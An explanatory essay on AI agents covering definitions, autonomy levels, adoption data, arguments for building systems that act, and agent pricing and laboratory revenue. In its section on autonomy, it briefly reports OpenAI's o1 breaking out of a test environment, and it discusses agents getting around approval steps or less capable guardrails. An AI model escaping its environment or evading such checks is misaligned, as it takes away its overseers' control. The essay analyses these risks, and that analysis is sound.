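# Who adopts AI agents first, and why companies build them

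## What an AI agent is and what counts as adopting one

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task for its user. The user sets a goal, and the agent plans how to reach it and takes several actions with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a programmer's command line, with little step-by-step direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Of the 30, twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own processes.

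Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different senses since the 1970s, and the companies that sell agents still define it differently (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). OpenAI defines agents by their results, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them by control, calling a system an agent if the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

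The definition of an agent affects how many users a study counts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling another program. Staufer and colleagues also require an agent to make at least three tool calls unaided, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely worded instructions. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of the search company Perplexity's browser agent, excludes web searches because they only fetch information. A chatbot that looks up a train time is arguably an agent under Anthropic's definition, but it doesn't meet the other two.

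### Chatbots, scripts and agents

A chatbot exchanges text with a person, who then has to carry out the task. If someone asks how to stop junk mail, a chatbot gives them instructions, while an agent with access to the mailbox can unsubscribe for them. This difference affects safety as well as convenience, because a person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does damage, whereas an agent's mistake can take effect directly.

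Companies also automated office work long before language models, usually with robotic process automation, which is software that imitates a clerk's clicks and keystrokes according to fixed rules. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places this software and agents on one continuum, ordered by how much of a task the designer fixes in advance and how much the system works out while it runs. The older software does the same thing every time and breaks when someone redesigns the screen it clicks on. An agent works out its steps as it runs instead of following a prewritten sequence.

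Many of the systems companies run fall between the two. In a workflow, a developer fixes the order of the steps and a language model carries out some of them, such as reading a complaint and choosing which department should get it. Most of the company deployments that the framework reports on were workflows. So a firm that announces it uses agents may well be running a fixed procedure with a language model at two or three steps.

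### Planning, acting, observing

An agent works in a loop. According to Yang and colleagues, the model plans, acts through a tool, and observes the result, repeating these three phases until the task is done. In one example from their study, a user asks to unsubscribe from all promotional email that arrives more than twice a month.

The model first turns the request into a rough plan: find the promotional messages, count them by sender, and unsubscribe from every sender above the limit. It then searches the mailbox, and the system adds the resulting list of messages to the text from which the model produces its next step. Suppose eleven senders are over the limit. The agent opens the unsubscribe link from one of them and reaches a page that requires the email address to be entered again. The plan had no step for this, so the model adds one, and the agent fills in the form. Another sender's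 link is dead, so the agent sets up a filter instead. A third sender is the user's bank, which sends offers and fraud warnings from the same address, so the right action depends on something the user never specified.

A chatbot would have stopped after the plan, and a script would have failed at the form unless its author had foreseen it. The bank is the hard case for an agent, because the agent can continue after a wrong guess as easily as after a right one, and later steps then build on the mistake. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends on when the agent has to stop and ask a person.

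### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Autonomy is how far an agent may act without a person approving each action. Feng and colleagues, in the essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort it into five levels and name each after the part left to the user. Applied to the mailbox, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | How the unsubscribing goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user works through the mailbox and calls on the agent for suggestions |
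| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the senders between them, and the user can take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks about preferences on the way, such as what to do about the bank |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a step with serious consequences |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes alone and leaves a log, and the user's only control is an off-switch |

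The essay's main argument is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this level does not simply rise with the model's ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that only does calculations can run all day unsupervised. More autonomy saves the user attention, which suits tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm, but it also removes the points at which a person would have noticed an error.

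Users also choose how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch that off. This complicates definitions that require autonomy. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, requires among other things that the system can act without approval at every step, so on a strict reading Claude Code would become an agent only when its user changes a setting. It is easier to treat autonomy as an adjustable property of every agent than as a requirement for being one.

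Knowing which product someone uses is therefore little help in judging how autonomously it runs. Staufer and colleagues found that ordinary chat in an application can run at level 1 while the same application's "deep research" mode reaches levels 3 to 5. Browser agents mostly run at levels 4 and 5. On the business platforms, a person sets up the agent by hand, often with some AI assistance, and an incoming email or a changed database entry can then start it with nobody watching. Review, meaning a person's check of the work before it takes effect, may happen at every step or not at all, and sales figures for the software can't be used to tell which.

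### Access, trial, frequent use and delegation

Adoption here means a person's or firm's first real use of agents. Intensity of use is how much work an adopter gives them after that. Delegation is handing over a whole task rather than asking for help with a step, so an adopter can use agents heavily without delegating anything. Headlines about AI adoption conflate these with each other and with having access to a tool or having tried it.

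These measures of adoption can give very different results for the same tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies an online labour market that gave workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The tool is not an agent, but the usage data are unusually clean. Of the workers with access, 64.6% tried it at least once, yet they used it for only 18.8% of the bids where they could have.

Which people adopt first also depends on whether adoption means trying an agent or continuing to use it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers Microsoft engineers who were offered a command-line agent called Copilot CLI in early 2026. The researchers had a list of everyone eligible, which most studies lack. They recorded who opened the tool and who stayed, meaning anyone active on at least 5 of the 14 days from first use. Engineers who had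 used an older Copilot in their code editor on more than 60 days of the preceding 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying the new agent than engineers who had never used the older one. But earlier users of the editor tool, both light and heavy, had 12 to 15% lower odds of staying. The researchers offer a plausible reason, which is that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to.

Company dashboards tend to record whether someone has used a tool at all, rather than whether they rely on it. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) points out that Microsoft's own dashboard counts as an active user anyone who took a single intentional action in the past 28 days. Young, a consultant, contrasts this with figures from ActivTrak, a firm that sells workplace monitoring. ActivTrak found that 82% of AI users keep going from one quarter to the next, and about 2% come to use AI consistently in their work.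 The 2% depends on where ActivTrak draws its line and covers AI tools of every kind, so it is a poor estimate for agents, but it agrees in direction with the cover-letter evidence.

Surveys of firms are even less precise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 17 to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The survey asks about AI in any business function, so a firm can count as a user if one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in producing goods or services. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes this change in its review of the data, and it makes comparisons across that date unreliable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the same survey and finds that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees,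 because large firms use it more.

These headline rates do not separate agents from other AI. In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues cite the survey with a warning about hype. The 62% figure is more than three times the Census share for AI of any kind half a year later, but the two surveys asked different populations, and McKinsey's figure includes organisations that were only experimenting.

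Delegation is the hardest of these facts to observe. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) distinguishes four layers of exposure to AI, each roughly a subset of the one before: what AI could do, what is on sale, what people use, and what they delegate. Conversation logs show what people use but not what they delegate, since one task may span several sessions and people can write a prompt without committing to anything. Lee, Cheon and Kim therefore study delegation through files of standing instructions that people write for their agents and publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. Such a file is good evidence that someone meant to hand over a task, but weaker evidence that the agent now does it.

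### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users over time. The share who have adopted it usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as few possible users remain. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, gives the example of the electric motor, which supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898. That share climbed steadily from 1900 to about 1940 and levelled off near 90%, presumably because other motors still suited some specialised jobs.

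Economists have two main explanations for the shape. The first is that some people gain more from adopting than others. If each person adopts once the benefit exceeds the cost, most people's benefits are close to the average, and the cost falls steadily, then the few who benefit most adopt first, followed by the large group near the average and finally those who benefit least. The second is that, even if everyone would gain equally, people learn about the technology from those who already have it. If a share *p* has adopted, new adoption depends on meetings between people who know about the technology and people who don't, so its speed is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.09 when a tenth have adopted, 0.25 when half have, and 0.09 again when nine tenths have.

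Differences in benefit and learning can both produce an S-shaped adoption curve, but they imply different things about early adopters. The sociologist Everett Rogers divided adopters by timing into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards; in ordinary use, "early adopter" covers his first two groups. If differences in benefit drive the curve, early adopters are those with the most to gain, and their results will overstate what later adopters can expect. If learning drives it, early adopters may just have been well connected, and later adopters could do just as well. Real cases mix the two, and some technologies never follow the curve. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* says that adoption follows an S "frequently, though not invariably".

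Applying the curve to agents also requires care because trying an agent takes little commitment. Hall stresses that a possible adopter is choosing between adopting now and adopting later. The costs of a new technology mostly come at the start and cannot be recovered, while the benefits are uncertain and arrive over years, so waiting can be the better choice. For the same reason, people who have adopted seldom go back. A factory owner who had bought electric motors was committed, but someone who has typed one request into a browser agent has spent only a minute and can stop using it the next day. The commitment comes later, when a firm connects an agent to its records and changes its procedures around it. The number of first uses could therefore rise quickly while the amount of delegated work stays low and follows a slower curve of its own.

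Users decide what to do with AI agents, but they can only adopt the ones that companies find worth building. The order of adoption therefore depends on what a company gains by building systems that act instead of systems that only advise. It also depends on what a person or firm gains by handing work to an agent, after counting the time it takes to explain the task and check the result.

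## Why developers build systems that act instead of systems that only advise

An AI company could sell advice and let its customers act on it. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even very advanced AI should take this form, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. A tool works out which action would best serve some aim and summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always keep these steps separate, so people could benefit from the calculation without the risk of a machine acting on it.

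Gwern Branwen's well-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gives an economic and a technical reason to expect systems that act to outcompete systems that only advise. The economic reason is that having a person approve and carry out advice adds delay and expense. The technical reason is that a system that can choose its own computations, data and experiments will become more capable than one that can't.

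### The cost of a person in the loop

The economic argument for systems that act rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps left unimproved limit how much faster a whole process can get. Suppose software works on a task for 54 minutes, and a person then spends six minutes deciding what to do with the result. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total from an hour to 11.4 minutes. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the total to about 6.5 minutes, and no further improvement to the software can bring it below six.

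Removing the person would have saved a tenth of the time at the start, but it saves more than nine tenths after the hundredfold improvement. So the incentive to remove the person grows as the software improves, even though the person is no slower than before. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can never more than double the firm's speed, while a rival without an overseer has no such limit.

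People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a wrong click, and the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Customers also mostly want results. Someone who asks for directions would usually prefer to arrive without driving, which driverless taxis now offer. Branwen expects buyers to choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

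The argument for systems that act is strong for long runs of small, fast decisions and weak for rare, large ones. Trading and chess are favourable examples because trading rewards speed and chess has a clear winner. If a company makes a decision once a year, having a person spend six minutes on it costs almost nothing. Speed also makes mistakes more expensive, as Branwen acknowledges in mentioning Knight Capital, an American trading firm. With few people involved in each decision, losses can mount before anyone finds the fault.

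### The gain from choosing data and experiments

Branwen puts more weight on the technical argument. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a machine part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it only receives results from randomly chosen temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 degrees and keep halving the remaining range, which takes ten tests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In problems of this kind, reaching an error of *ε* takes about 1/*ε* random examples but only about log(1/*ε*) chosen ones.

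The essay describes similar gains at every stage of building an AI. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. During training, it can select the examples it can learn the most from, and another program can search for a better network design. Some systems can also run experiments. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that none of those games contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

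Much of this has little to do with agents as defined here. A translation program that concentrates on certain words is making a choice, but it can't take actions such as sending an email. A developer could also use all these methods in training and then sell a product that only gives advice. Language models further complicate the argument because they acquired much of their ability by predicting the next word in a fixed body of text, the kind of training Branwen expected to fall behind. Developers then turned them into agents by connecting them to tools.

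The technical argument is stronger for a system that is already working on a task. A coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message has information that a chatbot can only guess at. Someone who asks for a research report wants only advice, but the report will probably be better if the system can search, read and search again. Acting improves the advice in these cases, so a developer has reason to build an agent even for customers who would never let it change anything.

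### Usefulness, training methods and rivalry

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith asks why anyone would build highly capable agents that make and carry out plans using a broad understanding of the world, including how power works in it. His main reason is that such agents are useful. Running a business or a scientific experiment means choosing actions for their likely results, often in new situations that allow little trial and error. A system that can't do this can't do much of the work.

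Such planners may also be the cheapest systems to build. If the best way to automate many tasks is to train one general planner and adapt it to each of them, developers will produce planners even for tasks that don't need one. Carlsmith compares this to a world where flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables even though customers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Planning could also emerge in a system that developers trained for something else, such as predicting text, and they might not be able to tell. A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that if someone asks an AI for the best plan using the resources they have, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because it is one of those resources.

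Carlsmith has doubts about his own case. Translation and protein classification don't seem to require this kind of planning, and he thinks people have often been wrong when they predicted that an AI would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. A company could also divide a chief executive's planning among several limited systems. One would propose plans, another would predict their earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. Together the systems would still be a planner, but a person could take over one part, such as the legal and ethical check. He expects pressure to automate that part too once the person becomes the slowest part of the process, the same problem the trading firm faces.

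In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if its users specify less of its method, if it affects the world more directly, if it behaves more as though it had a measurable objective, and if it plans further ahead. They expect more agentic systems to be cheaper to run, because they need less human intervention, and sometimes to perform better, because a system free to choose its method may find one its designers would have missed. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games against champion Lee Sedol looked confusing at the time, and AlphaGo won the match.

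The other incentives they describe are less commercial. Armed forces fear rivals whose weapons can act without a human decision. Researchers, companies and governments want the prestige of building such systems. Regulation did little to discourage them when the paper came out, since the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal and classified systems by their use and data, not by how agentic they were. These pressures help to explain why laboratories work on agents, but prestige doesn't explain why an accountancy firm would buy one.

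Chan and colleagues also consider whether buyers will refuse agents that don't work. They accept that deployed AI systems often fail at their task, but expect hype and heavy investment to outweigh this. Hype and investment could plausibly get products launched, but they seem less likely to keep customers, who can often see whether the work gets done.

### Bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can get the full value of AI without an all-purpose agent. Buyers pay for services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service requires every ability, so developers can assemble each one from components with limited tasks. Creating new services is itself a service, and AI can do a growing share of that work. Together these services would handle as wide a range of tasks as a single general agent. Engineers could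 also test components separately, reuse the ones that work, and have independent systems check each other's results.

Drexler also answers the argument from speed. He accepts that machines will take over missile guidance and financial trading, where delay can mean losing. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and it is often unclear what would count as a good result. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. An executive can pick one quickly, or approve in advance a strategy that allows fast responses.

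This conflicts with Branwen less than it seems to. Drexler objects to open-ended agents that modify themselves and pursue broad goals in the world. He counts agents with bounded tasks as services, so a browser agent that books a train ticket would qualify. He also concedes that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that people will probably build open-ended agents unless someone prevents it. His argument therefore gives a company little reason to stop at advice, but it does give a reason to keep each agent's task narrow and leave large decisions to people.

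### An AI scientist that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a powerful AI that only explains and predicts. This "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available observations and assign each theory a probability. An inference machine would then compute the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true. According to the paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would have almost no means to act because it would only compute probabilities.

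Bengio and colleagues hold that a system can design good experiments from probabilities without being trained to pursue goals of its own. If their proposal works, it undercuts Branwen's technical argument. They also suggest placing the Scientist AI between an agent and the world as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is above a set limit. This could weaken the economic argument too, because the guardrail would do part of the human reviewer's job at machine speed. However, the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find a way around it.

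The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues describe how easily someone could undo its main safeguard. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, use other software to carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. The adviser would then be part of an agent, much as language models became parts of agents. They also expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only solution. They agree with Branwen about the incentive, but want governments and developers to resist it.

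### Autonomy as a design decision

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept agents in general and object to the most autonomous ones. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls:

| What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|
| Only the text it produces | The whole course of the program |
| Which of several prepared paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
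| Which tool to call, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Which steps to take, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing, in the extreme case |

In every row but the last, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that runs its own code can create security holes that they didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. They also point out a drawback that tends to be missing from the economic argument: an agent that works in many steps can produce a chain of errors, which take people time to find and fix.

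The paper's boundary for full autonomy is hard to apply to the products now on sale. Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run code. But the paper's fuller definition requires code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent that works in one folder and asks before each command stays within such constraints. How dangerous a coding agent is therefore depends heavily on the restrictions that the developer or user chooses.

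*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes two separate ways to make this choice. Developers can limit an agent's tools or how long it works without its user. The essay recommends keeping the user in charge of high-stakes expert work, where someone has to answer for mistakes. It suggests that developers don't choose low autonomy more often because they compare agents on benchmarks that measure how accurately an agent completes tasks alone, and don't count whether it asks a well-timed question. The essay proposes tests in which agents work with a user, and certificates from an independent body stating how autonomously an agent behaves.

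One objection is that developers control an agent's permissions better than they control its behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, whether or not its developers want it to. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a fault in the test. If this is right, an approval button gives developers real control only if the agent can't get around it.

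Competition also limits developers' choice between systems that act and systems that only advise, but doesn't eliminate it. Any developer can add an approval step, but the step takes time and a rival can leave it out. Developers have the most freedom to keep people involved when customers want control or the law requires it. In biomedical research, for instance, Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight, so a competitor generally can't save time by omitting it.

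### What companies have sold since 2025

Developers have largely built agents, as Branwen predicted. By mid-2025 OpenAI had released Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, Cognition had released Devin, a programming agent, and Google had released Deep Research. But these launches show what developers want to sell, and developers have their own reasons to favour agents, including revenue and help with their research.

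Programming is the clearest case of a move from advice to action. Earlier assistants suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject, while coding agents edit the files, run the tests and try again. Programming suits agents because tests catch many mistakes before anyone relies on the code, and programmers can usually undo a bad change. But agents haven't simply replaced the older assistants. The Microsoft engineers who already used an assistant were less likely to keep using the new agent.

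General-purpose assistants now offer agents alongside chatbots, often as another mode of the same application. Branwen observed that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always limit itself to giving advice. Developers of these assistants apply that observation commercially by selling one system and letting users decide how much it does for each request.

Businesses have kept more control, often by running fixed workflows instead of agents that choose their own steps. An agent with access to a bank account could empty it, and Mitchell and colleagues reported in early 2025 that technology companies were also holding back agents that buy things on their own. As a compromise, an agent can ask for approval just before a risky step and do the rest of the task alone.

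People have tended to stay involved where a mistake is expensive or hard to undo. Branwen and Drexler could both explain this, but they would expect different things to happen as agents improve. If customers check payments before approving them only because agents are unreliable, they should stop checking once agents make fewer mistakes. If they want to make such decisions themselves, they will mostly keep doing so even as agents improve. Developers of products with adjustable approval, such as Claude Code, can investigate this by looking at which users switch approval off and for what kind of work.

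## How agents earn money for the companies that build them

The money a customer pays for an AI agent often passes through several companies. An insurer might pay a software firm for an agent that processes claims. The firm pays a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the language model the agent uses, and the laboratory pays a cloud company for the computers that run the model. Laboratories also sell their own agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both of which began as tools for programmers.

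Most of the money comes from businesses. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said they provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue too, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

### Wages and software subscriptions

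A chatbot may save an employee some time, but she still does the work and her employer still pays her whole salary, so the employer compares the chatbot's price with the price of her other software. An agent that finishes a task replaces hours of work that the employer would otherwise have to pay for. If a programmer on $60 an hour needs two hours to fix a bug, the employer saves money at any price below $120 minus the cost of explaining the task and checking the result.

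The wage is only an upper limit on the price, and competition between sellers can keep the price far below it. Outside programming, customers still pay about as much as they would for ordinary software. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes Anthropic's share-offering document, which puts average spending by people who don't write code at under $75 a month on the company's plan for large organisations. Programmers can use far more. Willison estimated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that his own coding agents had used $2,180 worth of computing at list prices in 30 days.

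### Why a long task costs more than a chat

Laboratories measure model use in tokens, which are small units of text, and usually bill by the token. A chat may use a couple of thousand tokens. An agent uses many more because it works in a loop, and at each step the model has to reprocess the instructions and everything that has happened so far.

Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 5,000 tokens of results. The model processes all the accumulated text again at each step, so it processes 10,000 tokens at the first step and 205,000 at the fortieth. The 40 steps total 4.3 million tokens, about two thousand times as many as a 2,000-token chat. Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the total.

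Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a price of $5 per million tokens for the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. At that price the chat costs one cent and the 40-step task costs $21.50. A real bill would differ, because laboratories generally charge less for text they have stored from an earlier step and more for text the model writes.

So a laboratory can earn much more from a customer by moving them from chatting to delegating. In September 2026, Rijo reports, Anthropic began merging its chat application with Cowork, its agent for office work, so that users can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. Newer models can use less computing for the same work. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. That saving would cut the cost of the $21.50 task to $12.90, and Anthropic's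 revenue would then fall unless customers gave its agents more work.

### Seats, tokens and outcomes

A builder can charge for each person with access (a "seat"), for each token, or for each completed outcome. Suppose a firm asks an agent to fix 20 faults in a month, each one of these 40-step tasks. The tokens cost $430 at list price. The table compares that bill with a $100 monthly subscription, the price of each of Willison's two plans, and with an invented price of $40 per working fix.

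| How the firm pays | Bill if 16 fixes work | Bill if 10 fixes work | Cost of each working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for a seat | $100 | $100 | $6.25 or $10 |
| $5 per million tokens | $430 | $430 | $26.88 or $43 |
| $40 per working fix | $640 | $400 | $40 in both cases |

When customers pay a flat price per seat, they know the bill in advance and the builder bears the cost of heavy use. Failed attempts take up the customer's time but don't add to the bill. The builder profits most from subscribers who rarely use the product, and it has a reason to restrict heavy users. Cursor, a popular coding tool, introduced such limits in June 2025 without much notice. It apologised in early July and promised refunds, but some programmers left for competitors, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). Heavy users can get much more than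 they pay for under flat pricing. Willison, for example, paid $200 for $2,180 worth of tokens. He reports that business customers now pay by the token.

Token pricing puts the risk of failure on the customer, who pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. In the short run, a builder earns more when its agent uses more tokens than a task needs. Competition limits this because customers can compare the cost of a finished task across models, but they may not know what a particular task will cost until it is over. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of usage costs, and other firms set token budgets. Anthropic nonetheless expects usage-based charges, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence", to keep providing most of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*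 (2026).

Under outcome pricing, the seller carries the risk that the agent fails. If the seller in the example buys its tokens from a laboratory at list price, it makes $210 when 16 fixes work and loses $30 when only 10 do. The seller therefore has a strong reason to make the agent more reliable and to turn away hard tasks. Customer service suits this arrangement because the work comes in small, separate cases. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation.

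When customers pay for an agent's results, it is hard to agree on what counts as success. A caller who gives up in frustration can look much like one whose problem the agent solved, and a software fix can pass its tests but break something else a month later. Outcome pricing therefore protects customers only from failures that appear before they are billed. It also rewards the seller for meeting the contract's definition of success, even if the customer is no better off.

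### What agents have earned

Most published figures are for annualised revenue, which takes the current rate of sales and projects it over a year. For a product that doubles its sales every few months, this is far more than it has actually earned. The two best-documented agent products are Claude Code and Cursor:

| Date | Claude Code, annualised | Cursor, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
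| February 2026 | About $2.5 billion | $2 billion |
| End of April 2026 | Over $10 billion | $3 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion | Over $4 billion |

Some of these figures are better sourced than others. Anthropic announced the first Claude Code figure, and PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, also gives the $2.5 billion. The two larger figures are less certain and come from *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. For Cursor, The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) takes the February and April figures from Bloomberg. The first and last Cursor figures come from a weaker source, Artvoice's *Cursor Is Being Acquired By SpaceX For $60 Billion* (2026), which attributes about $2.6 billion of the June figure to business customers.

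The columns can't be added together because Cursor has run mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of what its customers pay becomes revenue for those companies. Claude Code's sales also understate what Anthropic earns from agents, because other firms build agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May and over $65 billion by the end of July, according to CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

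OpenAI has publicised how many people use Codex. Weekly users rose from about 600,000 at the start of 2026 to more than 5 million by early June, when about a fifth of them were not software developers, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). By late August Codex had 20 million users. OpenAI's revenue grew much more slowly, by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits agents with part of the growth, alongside new models and price cuts. Free allowances had helped attract Codex users, so a large user count doesn't translate directly into sales.

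Sierra, a start-up that sells customer-service agents, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annualised revenue, about a tenth of Claude Code's at the time.

Revenue growth has recently slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Comparing the two companies' annualised revenue is risky because they calculate it differently. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI arrived at $70 billion, $20 billion too much (Business Today, *OpenAI revenue correction exposes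 $20 billion estimate gap*, 2026).

### Competition, computing bills and debt

Programmers have switched agents quickly, which makes it expensive for a laboratory to fall behind. In the first quarter of 2026, Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code. One tracking firm estimated that Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August. Prices have also fallen. Anthropic told investors that cheaper new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

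Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September 2026 essay that the whole industry should slow down so that safety research can catch up (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share-offering document to mean that Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other measures only if its rivals do too.

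Laboratories also have to book computing capacity years before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A year of sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in slightly less, about $68 billion. Anthropic can cover the difference, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. But its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth a combined $252 billion, require it to pay "regardless of actual usage". It therefore gains from almost any work that uses this capacity, and long agent tasks use it faster than chats do.

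For now, Anthropic has too few computers. It had to buy extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter, at much higher prices, which was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. The shortage gives it a reason to favour the customers who pay most per token. It would be under more pressure to find new uses for agents if the new capacity arrived without enough demand to fill it.

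The cloud companies that build the data centres do much of the borrowing. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England said that the largest of them were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt during the year (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank put these companies' total AI-related exposure at over $4 trillion and warned that their financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue (Bloomberg, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, 2026). In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank noted that profit forecasts for the sector depend partly on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

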